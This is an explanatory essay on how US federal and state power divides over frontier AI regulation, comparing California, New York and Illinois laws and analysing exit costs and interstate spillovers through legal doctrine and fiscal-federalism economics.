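# State and federal power to regulate advanced AI development under the constitution

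## How is power over AI development divided between Washington and the states?

Both Congress and the state legislatures can regulate companies that develop artificial intelligence. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Congress had passed no comparable law when Illinois acted in July 2026. At the signing, Governor J.B. Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, Capitol News Illinois reported.

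These laws raise an old constitutional question about whether courts should treat a rule differently because a state or city made it rather than the national government. The question is disputed because companies that dislike a jurisdiction's rules may be able to leave, and leaving a city is far easier than leaving a country. The rules may also affect people elsewhere who had no vote on them.

### What the Constitution assigns to each level

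The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution grants it. Article I lists most of Congress's powers, and its Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States". The Supreme Court has read the clause broadly since the late 1930s. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), it held that Congress could ban patients from growing marijuana at home for their own use because such growing, in total, affects a national market. But in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools because carrying a gun there is not an economic activity. Training a large model to sell access to it nationwide is plainly an economic activity, so a court seems unlikely to deny Congress the power to regulate it.

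State legislatures need no such grant, because each state has a general authority, the police power, to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of its people. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the classic illustration, the Court upheld the fine on a man who had refused a smallpox vaccination that the Cambridge board of health required under a state statute. California could therefore legislate on AI catastrophes without a clause in the federal constitution authorising it to do so, as long as it did nothing the constitution forbids.

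Two of those limits come from the structure of the union. Under the Supremacy Clause in Article VI, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is known as preemption. Several bills in Congress and an executive order of December 2025 seek preemption of state AI laws. Courts also infer from the Commerce Clause that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has not acted. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

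Cities and counties have no independent place in this division of power. States create them and can enlarge, shrink or abolish them. When Pennsylvania merged the city of Allegheny into Pittsburgh against the wishes of most Allegheny voters, the Supreme Court held in *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907) that the federal constitution gave those voters no protection. A city ordinance counts as an act of the state when courts apply federal constitutional limits.

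When someone claims that a law violates an individual right, courts choose among three levels of scrutiny, that is, how much justification they demand:

- **Rational basis** requires only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim, and so in 1955 the Court let Oklahoma forbid opticians to fit old lenses into new frames without a prescription, though it thought the rule might often be wasteful.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** requires that the law substantially advance an important aim, and in 1976 the Court used it to strike down another Oklahoma law, which let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21.
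- **Strict scrutiny** requires the narrowest means to a compelling aim, a test that an Arizona town failed in 2015 because its code put tighter limits on signs pointing to church services than on political signs.

The level of scrutiny ordinarily depends on the right at stake and how the law classifies people. Most business regulation gets rational basis review. A law that makes a company publish statements may get stricter review, because the First Amendment also protects the right not to speak. Lawsuits against state AI laws have already raised free-speech claims.

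### Rules on development and rules on use

State AI laws fall into two groups that raise different constitutional problems. Rules on use govern what people and organizations do with a model, such as screening job applicants, running a companion chatbot or posting a deepfake for a political campaign. Rules on development govern how a company builds, tests and secures the model, through safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislation, called California's SB 53 the first of its kind because its duties fall on developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and not on "deployers", the businesses that use AI tools with their customers. Rules on use remain a large part of state AI legislation. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counted more than a dozen AI laws from California in that year alone,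 some of them on companion chatbots.

Some laws regulate both the development and the use of AI. Colorado's SB 205, as the legislature passed it in 2024, put duties on both the makers and the users of systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and the frontier laws cover a developer's own internal use of its models. The distinction still matters for federalism because of where the regulated act takes place. An employer can follow different hiring rules in Denver and Dallas, but a developer trains a model once and uses the same model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) to serve customers in every state. It therefore cannot easily secure the weights more strictly for New Yorkers than for everyone else.

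### The three laws on frontier developers

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill by Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, then signed Wiener's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. SB 53 had passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She signed the replacement in March 2026, and its text appears in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) and its companion bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with SB 315, which passed the state's House unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

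Long passages of the texts are identical, and they overlap so heavily that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as one regulatory template. Most of the wording comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised,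 or escaping control. The states excluded the federal government's lawful activity from this definition.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds the largest new duty. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The auditor checks the company's compliance with the act's framework and disclosure requirements, including its internal controls, but does not have to test the model itself.

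| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); more duties for large ones (revenue over $500 million) | Same thresholds; exempts academic research at accredited colleges in New York | Same thresholds |
| Documents to publish | Large developers: a safety framework, with yearly review. All: a transparency report with each new model | Same | Same, but the framework duty starts in 2028 |
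| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, for large developers, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Registration | None | Large developers: disclosure statement every two years and a share of the office's costs | Large developers: disclosure statement every year and a fee |
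| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Same as New York |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Enacted text | California Legislature | New York State Legislature | Illinois General Assembly |

Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) contains California's penalty clause, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its starting date. New York's act is now part of the state's General Business Law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives the 2027 date. All three states shorten the reporting time to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must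 then tell the appropriate authority, such as the police.

None of the three states sets a technical safety standard. A large developer writes and publishes its own framework, and failing to follow it violates state law. The main penalty sections apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. These laws therefore burden developers mostly through paperwork, outside scrutiny and the loss of freedom to depart quietly from a published policy.

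### Which contact with the state triggers the duty?

A state might claim authority over a developer because the company has a laboratory in the state, customers there, or a model that could hurt people there. The three legislatures differed in how they addressed these grounds, and two barely addressed them.

New York's text is the clearest. Section 1425 confines the whole act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State." A model developed in a Manhattan laboratory is covered even if it has no customers in the state. Having customers in New York is probably enough too, because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, copying or modification. The section limits which models the act covers, but it does not limit a developer's duties to its work in New York. A developer whose only link with the state is its subscribers there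 must still describe in its framework how it protects weights on servers in Texas and how it manages internal use in San Francisco.

The act still leaves some cases unclear. It does not define "operating", so a question typed in Buffalo and answered by a server in Virginia might count as operation in one state or in both. It also does not settle whether a developer that releases weights for anyone to download deploys them where it uploads them or where a New Yorker receives them. A company that wanted to avoid the act by refusing New York customers would need answers to both questions. The college exemption covers only accredited institutions in New York State, so a New Jersey university that trained a frontier model and made it available in New York would not qualify. The dormant Commerce Clause is meant to limit such distinctions between insiders and outsiders.

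SB 53 has no counterpart to section 1425. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to, and neither the definition nor the main duties mention any contact with California. The revenue test applies regardless of where the revenue comes from. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* notes that the law is not expressly limited to developers based in the state, and predicts that California will apply it to companies that sell AI products there, as it does with other laws. That prediction is sensible, but it concerns enforcement. Read literally, the law would require a safety framework from a company in Tokyo with no office or customers in California. For now the gap may make little practical difference, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all headquartered in the state.

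Illinois's law is the hardest to interpret. Under section 18, a large developer must have an up-to-date disclosure statement on file before it builds, releases or runs a frontier model even partly within Illinois. The section closely follows New York's registration rule, but the Illinois legislature did not copy New York's general scope clause, and its sections on frameworks, audits and incident reports have no territorial limit. The text does not settle whether section 18's limit applies to those sections too. Section 18 could be a sign of whom the legislature had in mind throughout. But courts often reason that a legislature which writes a limit into one section and omits it from others meant the omission. On the other hand, courts commonly presume that a state legislates for its own territory unless it clearly says otherwise.

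None of the three laws applies merely because harm occurs within the state. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply wherever the victims live, so an incident in Ohio can require a report to New York if the model is available there. If a developer keeps a model entirely out of New York, the RAISE Act would not apply to it, even if someone abroad used it to make a pathogen that killed New Yorkers. Protecting residents from injury is the core of the police power, but New York's legislature tied its law to the presence of the model rather than the victims. It had a practical reason, because reports and frameworks are useful only before anyone knows where the harm will occur.

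### The same dispute between states and their cities

States that object to federal preemption of their AI laws have preempted local ones. According to the legislative counsel's digest, California's SB 53 preempts any rule that a city, county or local agency adopts on or after January 1, 2025, if it is specifically related to regulating frontier developers "with respect to their management of catastrophic risk." Wiener introduced the bill six days after that date, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The governor signed it nine months after the cut-off, so the act also preempts any such rule adopted while the bill was pending.

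The clause covers a narrow subject. San Francisco could not impose its own safety framework requirement on OpenAI, but it could still apply its zoning rules to a data centre or regulate how local employers use chatbots to screen applicants. Section 35 of the Illinois act goes further and declares the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State." Davis Wright Tremaine describes this as preemption of local AI regulation generally, but section 35 mentions only frontier models. It is arguable whether a Chicago ordinance on customer-service chatbots would regulate "frontier models" if the chatbots run on one. New York's act has no such clause, and under section 1424 its duties add to those imposed by other law.

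State preemption of local law also resembles federal preemption of state law. Under California's constitution, a city ordinance that conflicts with the state's general laws is void. In *Building Industry Assn. v. City of Livermore*, a California court held that the state had taken over the whole field of housing standards, but it upheld a city's stricter rule on residential fire sprinklers because state statutes allowed stricter local standards to suit local climate, geology or topography. Congress can likewise take over a field and still let states set stricter rules.

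Some cities are partly protected from state legislation. California's charter cities are "supreme and beyond the reach of legislative enactment" in their municipal affairs, according to an opinion reproduced on FindLaw. San Francisco is a charter city, but it would struggle to argue that preventing a billion-dollar cyberattack is a municipal affair. Illinois cities with home-rule powers have a weaker argument, because the state's constitution lets the legislature claim exclusive control of a power, and section 35 invokes that provision by number.

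The arguments for a single state rule also appear in the federal debate. If every city wrote its own framework requirement, developers would face overlapping demands, and the harm from a catastrophe would extend beyond any one city. If these reasons justify California in overriding San Francisco's rules, they also lend some support to Congress overriding California's. However, a state can generally take power from its cities because it granted them that power, whereas Congress did not create the states' police power and can override its exercise only through a valid federal law.

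### Does it matter who made the rule?

All three states let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that state officials have designated as equivalent or stricter. Illinois extends this to its whole act, provided the federal rule also requires comparable independent audits. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rule also violates state law, so a state could enforce a federal standard.

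Existing constitutional doctrine does make the level of government matter for some purposes. If Congress enacted SB 53 word for word, a developer could still bring a free-speech claim against the duty to publish, and a court would still apply rational basis review to most of the rest. But the dormant Commerce Clause would not apply, because it restrains states and their localities, not Congress. No one could object that California was regulating a laboratory in Texas, and under the Supremacy Clause the rule would override conflicting state law instead of being open to federal preemption.

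Whether a rule comes from a state or the federal government already matters constitutionally, but people disagree about whether it should matter more or less. Those who favour closer review of state rules can argue that people in other states bear part of the cost but cannot vote in California or New York. The reply is that a company can leave a state but can hardly leave the United States, so a mistaken federal rule may be more dangerous. Both arguments depend on what leaving a state would actually cost frontier developers and how much a state's rules affect people elsewhere. Courts built the doctrine on cases about factories, trucks and farms, and if those facts turn out differently for AI, it is an open question whether the level of government that made the rule should matter constitutionally.

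## How costly is it to leave a state's AI rules, compared with federal ones?

A company that dislikes a state's AI law can try to change the law or leave the state. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Voice includes voting, lobbying and complaining, while exit means taking one's business or home elsewhere. Legislators pay more attention to critics who might leave, but critics who do leave are no longer there to argue. A company has no vote, so it relies on lobbying and the threat of exit. Legislators can discount that threat if leaving would cost the company more than obeying.

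### Choosing a government by moving

Much of the economic case for exit comes from Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). The economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had found no market-like way to determine how much a government should spend on public goods such as policing. If people expect to be taxed according to how much policing they say they want, they have a reason to understate it, since they will benefit from the patrols anyway. Tiebout replied that people show which local services they want by choosing where to live. Parents may choose a suburb that spends heavily on schools, while a golfer may choose a town with a municipal course.

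Tiebout's model makes seven assumptions. Residents can move freely, they know what each community taxes and spends, and they have many communities to choose from. They do not need a job nearby, and Tiebout suggests imagining that everyone lives on dividends. Services in one community neither help nor harm people in another. Each community has an ideal size, and it recruits residents when it is too small and discourages them when it is too big. Tiebout knew that real moves are costly. If lifeguards won higher wages, he wrote, residents who did not care about the beach would have to weigh the extra tax against the cost of moving. He also noted that his argument applied "with less force" to state governments.

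Two of the assumptions conflict, as Hills (2009) explained in *Federalism and Public Choice*. People have many jurisdictions to choose from only if most are small, but a small jurisdiction's policies are more likely to affect its neighbours. The conflict is severe for an AI model that people use in all fifty states. The assumption about knowledge may be easier to satisfy. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* used a survey of more than 500 households to argue that a well-informed minority of movers can put enough pressure on local governments to benefit everyone. A frontier developer with a legal department is at least as well informed as those households.

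*The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2006) sets out another argument based on the model, that competition for residents restrains officials. Those who waste money or take too much for themselves lose residents to other towns, much as an inefficient firm loses customers. By the same reasoning, a state cannot burden a company by much more than the company would lose by escaping the rule.

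### Moving the laboratory or refusing the customers

A developer can move the regulated work to another state (relocation exit) or stop serving people in the state that made the rule (market exit). Relocating takes time and means losing staff and buildings, while leaving the market means losing customers. Which exit works depends on what contact with the state triggers the rule.

| What triggers the rule | Does moving the work away help? | Does refusing local customers help? | Example |
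|---|---|---|---|
| Work or property in the state | Yes | No | Building permits for a data centre |
| Serving people in the state | No | Yes | Illinois's 2025 law on AI therapy |
| Either of these | Only if the company also refuses customers | Only if the company also moves its work | New York's RAISE Act |
| No stated contact | Unclear | Unclear | California's SB 53 |

A laboratory that moved from Manhattan to Austin would therefore gain nothing under the RAISE Act as long as it kept its New York subscribers. Reincorporating in another state would not help either, because none of the three frontier laws depends on where a developer is incorporated. A company can incorporate in Delaware without relocating, and Hills observes that such choices involve mobility only metaphorically.

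### How much a state can impose before a company leaves

Suppose a firm earns $1 billion a year, all from American customers, including $140 million in a large state and $3 million in a small one. One of these states then passes a rule that applies to anyone serving its residents and costs $20 million a year to follow. If it is the small state, the firm leaves, because it saves $20 million and gives up only $3 million. If it is the large state, the firm stays and complies, because leaving would mean giving up $140 million to save $20 million.

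The large state could impose costs of up to about $140 million a year before the firm would do better to leave, and the small state up to about $3 million. Congress could impose up to about $1 billion, seven times the large state's limit, because the firm could escape a federal rule only by giving up the whole national market. No legislature is likely to go that far, but Congress could make a much more expensive mistake than either state before the firm would leave.

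These figures assume that serving another customer costs almost nothing, but a developer pays for computing power every time someone uses its model. If the firm kept only ten cents of each dollar after such costs, the large state would be worth $14 million a year to it, and the $20 million rule would drive it out. Training costs do not affect this calculation, since the firm pays them whether or not it serves that state.

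The calculation changes again if the firm cannot make a separate product for one state. Suppose the rule requires a change to the model that costs two cents for every dollar of sales. If the firm can make the change for the large state alone, it pays $2.8 million a year. If it has to change the model everywhere, it pays $20 million, and it still complies because leaving the state would lose it $140 million in sales. A state with 14 percent of the firm's sales has then changed the product for all the firm's customers. If the firm could make a separate version for $8 million a year, it would do so for the large state but not for the small one, where it has only $3 million in sales.

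Once the firm has changed its model for the large state, an identical rule in the small state costs it almost nothing, and it has no reason to leave either state. The frontier laws resemble this case, since a developer can use much the same safety framework in California and New York. The main additional expense in Illinois is the yearly audit, so a developer would weigh the cost of the audit, rather than of the whole act, against its Illinois revenue. To avoid the shared requirements, it would have to leave all three states, which together have about a fifth of the country's population.

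### Companies that have left

Some digital-currency companies left New York after its financial regulator began in 2015 to require a "BitLicense" from companies that held customers' digital currency or exchanged it for dollars. *Bitcoin company ditches New York, blaming new regulations* (Roberts, 2015) reports that ShapeShift, a currency-exchange start-up, stopped serving New York customers about a week after the final rule appeared. *Behind the "exodus" of bitcoin startups from New York* (Roberts, 2015), published around the application deadline that August, lists ten more companies that had left. Some moved their offices out of the state, and others stopped serving New Yorkers.

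The application fee was $5,000, but the exchange Coinsetter told Roberts it had spent nearly $50,000 on applying, and Bitstamp, another exchange, put its cost at about $100,000. Jesse Powell, the head of the San Francisco exchange Kraken, said the entire New York market was not worth the cost of compliance (CoinDesk, *Bitcoin Exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex Cut Services in New York*). Better-funded companies such as Coinbase and Circle stayed, and 22 companies applied for licences. Each company's decision depended on how much business it did in New York, even though New York is the country's financial capital.

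New York's rules applied to companies based outside the state. They covered business "involving New York or New York Residents", according to Bitfinex's *BitLicense Restrictions for New York Customers* (2015), so the Hong Kong exchange told its New York customers to withdraw their cryptocurrency within a week of the deadline. A company that leaves a state also has to keep that state's residents from using its service. When New York's attorney general sent Kraken a questionnaire in 2018, Powell refused to answer it and said that leaving in 2015 "pays another dividend today", CoinDesk (2018) reported. Five months later, the attorney general's office referred Kraken and two other exchanges to the financial regulator over possible violations. Bitcoin Magazine (2018) took this to imply that Kraken might still be letting New Yorkers trade, though the referral did not establish that it was.

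Cost may not have been the only problem with the licence. *New York Set Its Sights on Being a Global Bitcoin Hub* (2016), a Reuters report published in Fortune, attributes the state's lost momentum to the departure of the regulator's chief, which left the licensing process unsettled while rivals caught up. Companies may leave a state because it is slow to approve them, even if they could afford to follow its rules.

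Pornography websites have left much larger markets over laws that require them to check visitors' ages. Pornhub blocked visitors from Utah in 2023 and from Texas, the second most populous state, in 2024. It had complied in Louisiana, where its owner said traffic then fell by about 80 percent. When complying drives away most customers, a company that leaves gives up only the few who would have stayed, so a state's population is a poor guide to how much its legislature can demand.

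AI therapy is the closest case to the frontier laws. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy "to the public in this State", including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Slingshot AI stopped people in Illinois from setting up profiles on Ash, its chatbot marketed for therapy, as Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reported. Relocating would have made no difference, because Slingshot is already based outside Illinois, in New York, according to ClearHealthCosts (2026). The company also urged Illinois users, in a message in the app, to email their legislators, Fortune (2025) reported.

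Earkick, another mental health chatbot, stayed in Illinois. Its makers dropped therapy and medical terms from its description, according to Fortune, and called parts of the law "very muddy". The law exempts apps sold only as self-help, and violations can cost $10,000 each, Quartz (2026) notes. Szoke, a researcher at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, also finds important ambiguities in the act. Changing a product's label may therefore be cheaper than leaving, at least until the state or a court clarifies what counts as self-help. Illinois had banned Ash's service unless a licensed professional conducted it, and blocking Illinois users was one way to obey, so Ash's departure does not prove that the law was too expensive to follow.

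No frontier developer appears to have left a state, or withheld a model from one, because of its AI law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a warning from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, that inconsistent state rules could lead some services to withdraw, with particularly heavy costs for smaller businesses. The lack of departures so far is weak evidence against this industry prediction, since only California's law is in force and all three laws mostly require paperwork. Developers would have a much stronger reason to leave a state that banned a popular feature or required an expensive change to the model itself.

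### Start-ups, open-weight publishers and users

A large developer would lose a lot of revenue by leaving any big state, and it can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over many customers. Most start-ups fall well below the thresholds in the frontier laws, but state rules on hiring tools or companion chatbots can still apply to them, and they have fewer customers to spread the cost over. A $50,000 application is trivial for a company the size of Coinbase but a serious expense for one with ten employees. A start-up with few customers in a state loses little revenue by leaving, but it gives up the chance to grow there, and those lost opportunities add up if it has to leave several states.

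Open-weight publishers, which release a model's weights for anyone to download, can hardly leave just one state's market. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can refuse accounts and block internet addresses from one state. An open-weight publisher loses that control once it releases the weights, because other people can copy them and pass them on. In 2024, Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images withheld rights from people living in the European Union. Such a licence can make use unlawful, but it cannot stop a download. A publisher that wants to be sure of keeping a model out of Illinois may have to withhold it everywhere, even if it earns nothing in Illinois.

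Ordinary users are the people in Tiebout's model, who choose a government by moving, but moving house is very expensive for someone who only wants a different chatbot. Their political voice is weak too. *Democracy, Foot Voting, and the Case for Limiting Federal Power* (Somin 2015) puts the chance that one vote decides a presidential election at about 1 in 60 million, and describes the chance in state elections as higher but still extremely low. Users can, however, switch products without moving. People in Illinois can still ask general-purpose chatbots for help, as Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* points out. Slingshot complained of this in its message to users. The complaint is self-interested, but customers do lose out when a company decides to leave a state, because they have to find a substitute that may be worse.

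### Are AI laboratories tied to California?

Schragger (2019), in *Federalism, Metropolitanism, and the Problem of States*, argues that economists and lawyers have exaggerated how easily businesses move. Technology and finance companies gain from being near one another, because workers can change jobs without changing cities and ideas spread through personal contact. A company's best location therefore depends on where other companies already are. Schragger concludes that businesses choose among metropolitan regions rather than states, and that cities can regulate and tax more than the standard theory predicts before companies leave.

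One of Schragger's examples is Amazon's search for a second headquarters. Cities and states offered billions of dollars in subsidies, and Amazon chose New York City and the Washington area, which were already among the most productive regions in the country. It then withdrew from the New York site after local political opposition. The example supports his view of what attracts companies, but it also shows that a company can abandon a site before it has built anything there.

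The location of AI laboratories largely supports him. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs just to the south. These companies do not need to be near their customers, who are everywhere, or their computers. OpenAI's flagship data centre campus is in Abilene, Texas. They could have put their researchers somewhere far cheaper, so staying in the Bay Area suggests that they value the concentration of skilled people there. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021 but opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023, apparently because its head office was easier to move than its engineers.

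Laboratories can also operate outside the Bay Area, however. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the leading American developers have opened offices in several other cities. The Bay Area's advantages make a sudden departure unlikely, but if California's rules became much more expensive, a developer could still shift work gradually by hiring elsewhere, without announcing that it was leaving.

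Schragger's argument also implies that some states have more power than others. He notes that metropolitan areas often cross state lines. A laboratory in Manhattan could move across the river to New Jersey and keep most of its staff, while one in San Francisco would have to move some 200 miles to reach Nevada. Regional ties therefore make it harder for a company to leave California than New York, and they give no leverage to a state without an AI industry. They also have no effect on a company's ability to leave a state's market, since OpenAI can block users in Illinois without moving any of its engineers.

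### Data centres before and after construction

Data centres are easier to place than research staff, because a training cluster needs land, power and network connections more than a large pool of specialists nearby. A company can choose the state with the best terms before it builds. Once the data centre is built, the company can move the servers at some expense, but it cannot move the building, the substation or the grid connection.

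Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company plans to spend $2 billion on a site and the state then proposes a charge of $50 million a year. The company will go to another state if it has an equally good site, but once the company has spent the $2 billion, it will probably stay and pay the charge. Texas's pause on grid approvals in August 2026 raises the same problem. A company still comparing sites can look in another state, but one with a half-built campus and no grid connection must wait or write off much of what it has spent.

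Companies that can no longer leave a state can still influence its politics. Schragger points out that the steel and car industries had great political influence in the upper Midwest even though they had invested heavily in plants there that they could not move. A data centre owner can likewise lobby the state after construction, or ask for long-term commitments on taxes and electricity before it builds.

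### Leaving the country

A federal rule removes the option of moving to a more lenient state. Somin calls the burden of leaving the country "vastly greater" than that of leaving a state or locality, but he was writing about people, who would leave behind their jobs, families and citizenship. For a developer, the difference depends partly on which activity the law regulates, as it does between states. If Congress regulated only training on American soil, a developer could train in Canada and keep selling to Americans, though it might lose staff who would not move. If Congress regulated everyone who served Americans, training in Canada would not avoid the rule unless the developer also gave up its American customers.

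Foreign revenue makes that loss easier to survive. If the invented firm earned another $1 billion abroad, it could leave the United States and remain in business, although leaving would still cost it $1 billion a year. National governments also face some pressure from firms that could leave, and Schragger notes that capital moving between countries pushes them towards policies that businesses favour. But although a developer would lose very little money if it stopped serving one small state, it would struggle to threaten credibly to leave the country if most of its researchers were in the Bay Area and a large share of its customers were in the United States.

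## When do one state's AI rules affect people in other states?

A developer that stays in a large state and follows its rules often changes its product for customers everywhere. The rules then have benefits and drawbacks for people in other states, which economists call spillovers. Suppose New York required an extra month of testing before each release. Users in Ohio would also wait the extra month and might pay higher prices, but they would be safer if the testing stopped a model from helping someone build a weapon.

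Lax rules in one state can endanger people in others. If a developer there secures its model weights poorly and criminals steal them and use them to attack hospitals, the victims could be anywhere. Gerken and Dawson give an older example in *Living Under Someone Else's Law*. Weak gun laws in Virginia and Georgia allow firearms to flow into New York along a route known as the "Iron Pipeline".

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) similarly argues that a country gains only a brief lead by dropping its safeguards to win an AI race, because rivals catch up within months, and that every country is then exposed to unsafe systems. The argument applies less strongly to American states. New York's law covers developers in states with weaker rules if they serve New Yorkers, and Congress can bind every state, while nations have no common legislature.

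### Oates's decentralization theorem

*Fiscal Federalism* (1972), by the economist Wallace Oates, gives the standard account of which level of government should act. Under its decentralization theorem, local governments that each choose the best level of a public service for their own residents do at least as well as a central government that provides one level everywhere, and they do better where people's needs or tastes differ from place to place. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (Koethenbuerger, 2007) explains that the theorem holds only if centralizing would save no money and no jurisdiction's choice affects another.

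A central government could in principle set a different policy for each place. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, doubts that it would, because central governments know less about local needs and face political pressure to treat everyone alike. His rough guide, for regulation as well as spending, is to give each task to the lowest level of government whose territory contains both its benefits and its costs.

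A rule on how a city's schools use chatbots fits that guide well, since most of the people it affects live in the city. Rules on frontier development fit it badly because their effects cross state lines, and one federal review of a safety framework would cost less than several state reviews. States also gain little from tailoring such rules to local preferences, because a developer serves the same model to everyone. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposes a similar division, in which the federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states would handle children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud.

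The comparison changes if Congress passes a poor rule or none. Koethenbuerger shows that larger spillovers do not always strengthen the case for centralising. When local governments would spend more on a service than the central government would, larger spillovers let people elsewhere benefit more from that spending. By analogy, if California demands more safety than Congress would, people in Ohio get some of the added safety. Whether they are better off overall depends on how much the rule burdens them.

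### How a state can choose the wrong rule

A legislature that cares only about its own residents compares the benefits and costs inside the state, but finding the efficient policy requires counting them wherever they occur. Two hypothetical rules show how far these calculations can differ. In the first example, a state with many users but few laboratories considers a testing rule that would delay releases nationwide. In the second, a state with most of the laboratories considers a rule on securing model weights.

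| | Testing rule | Security rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost inside the state | 10 | 30 |
| Cost elsewhere | 90 | 10 |
| Benefit inside the state | 15 | 24 |
| Benefit elsewhere | 45 | 176 |
| Net effect on the state | +5 | −6 |
| Net effect on the nation | −40 | +160 |

The first state adopts the testing rule because its residents gain 5, even though the nation loses 40. The second state rejects the security rule because its residents would lose 6, even though the nation would gain 160.

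Let B and C be a rule's total benefits and costs, and let b and c be the shares of each that fall inside the state. The state adopts the rule if bB is greater than cC, or equivalently if B/C is greater than c/b. The nation gains if B/C is greater than 1. For the testing rule, B/C is 0.6 and c/b is 0.4, so the state adopts a rule whose total costs exceed its total benefits. For the security rule, the state bears 75 percent of the costs and receives 12 percent of the benefits, so c/b is 6.25. B/C is 5, so the state rejects a rule that would benefit the nation.

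If a state's share of a rule's costs equals its share of the benefits, it makes the right choice even when most of the effects fall elsewhere. A state with 12 percent of each would adopt the security rule and reject the testing rule. Large spillovers alone therefore don't show that a state will choose badly. It matters more whether the people who pay for a rule live in the same places as the people it protects.

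Courts can correct only one of these errors, while Congress could correct both. A judge could strike down the testing rule, perhaps because it burdens interstate commerce, but could not enact the security rule that the other state rejected.

### Where the laboratories, users and victims are

Users and potential victims of a catastrophe live all over the country, so a state's share of the benefits should roughly follow its population. The laboratories are much more concentrated. Tech.co's *California AI Bill Places New Requirements on Top Companies* reports that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California, which has about 12 percent of the American population. The model predicts that California will be too lenient with developers, while states with many users and few laboratories will be too strict.

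The record fits this prediction loosely. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required yearly audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped the audits, lengthened the reporting deadline and capped penalties at a fixed sum, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois, which has far fewer laboratories, later required audits. But California acted before any other state, and three laws are too few to separate the effect of where laboratories are located from the effects of party politics or individual governors' views.

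A laboratory's location also does not determine who pays for compliance. If a developer raises prices to cover its compliance costs, its users pay, wherever they live. If its profits fall instead, its shareholders bear the loss, and many of them live outside California. The state bears most of the cost only when a rule reduces local jobs, wages or tax revenue, so the 75 percent in the invented case may be too high for rules that mostly require paperwork.

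Rules on how AI is used usually produce a closer match between the people who are protected and the people who lose access to a product. Illinois's restrictions on AI therapy protect people in Illinois, who also lose access when a company withdraws. Slingshot could block users in Illinois without changing its service in Ohio. A state is more likely to choose well when the same residents experience both effects.

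Competition for laboratories could make states even more lenient, as each weakens its rules to attract business from the others. Economists call this a race to the bottom. Oates doubted that such races do much damage. The Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the states in the 1980s, and the studies he reviewed found no resulting decline in environmental quality or in spending on pollution control. A simulation he cited put the typical loss from tax competition at about three cents per dollar of revenue.

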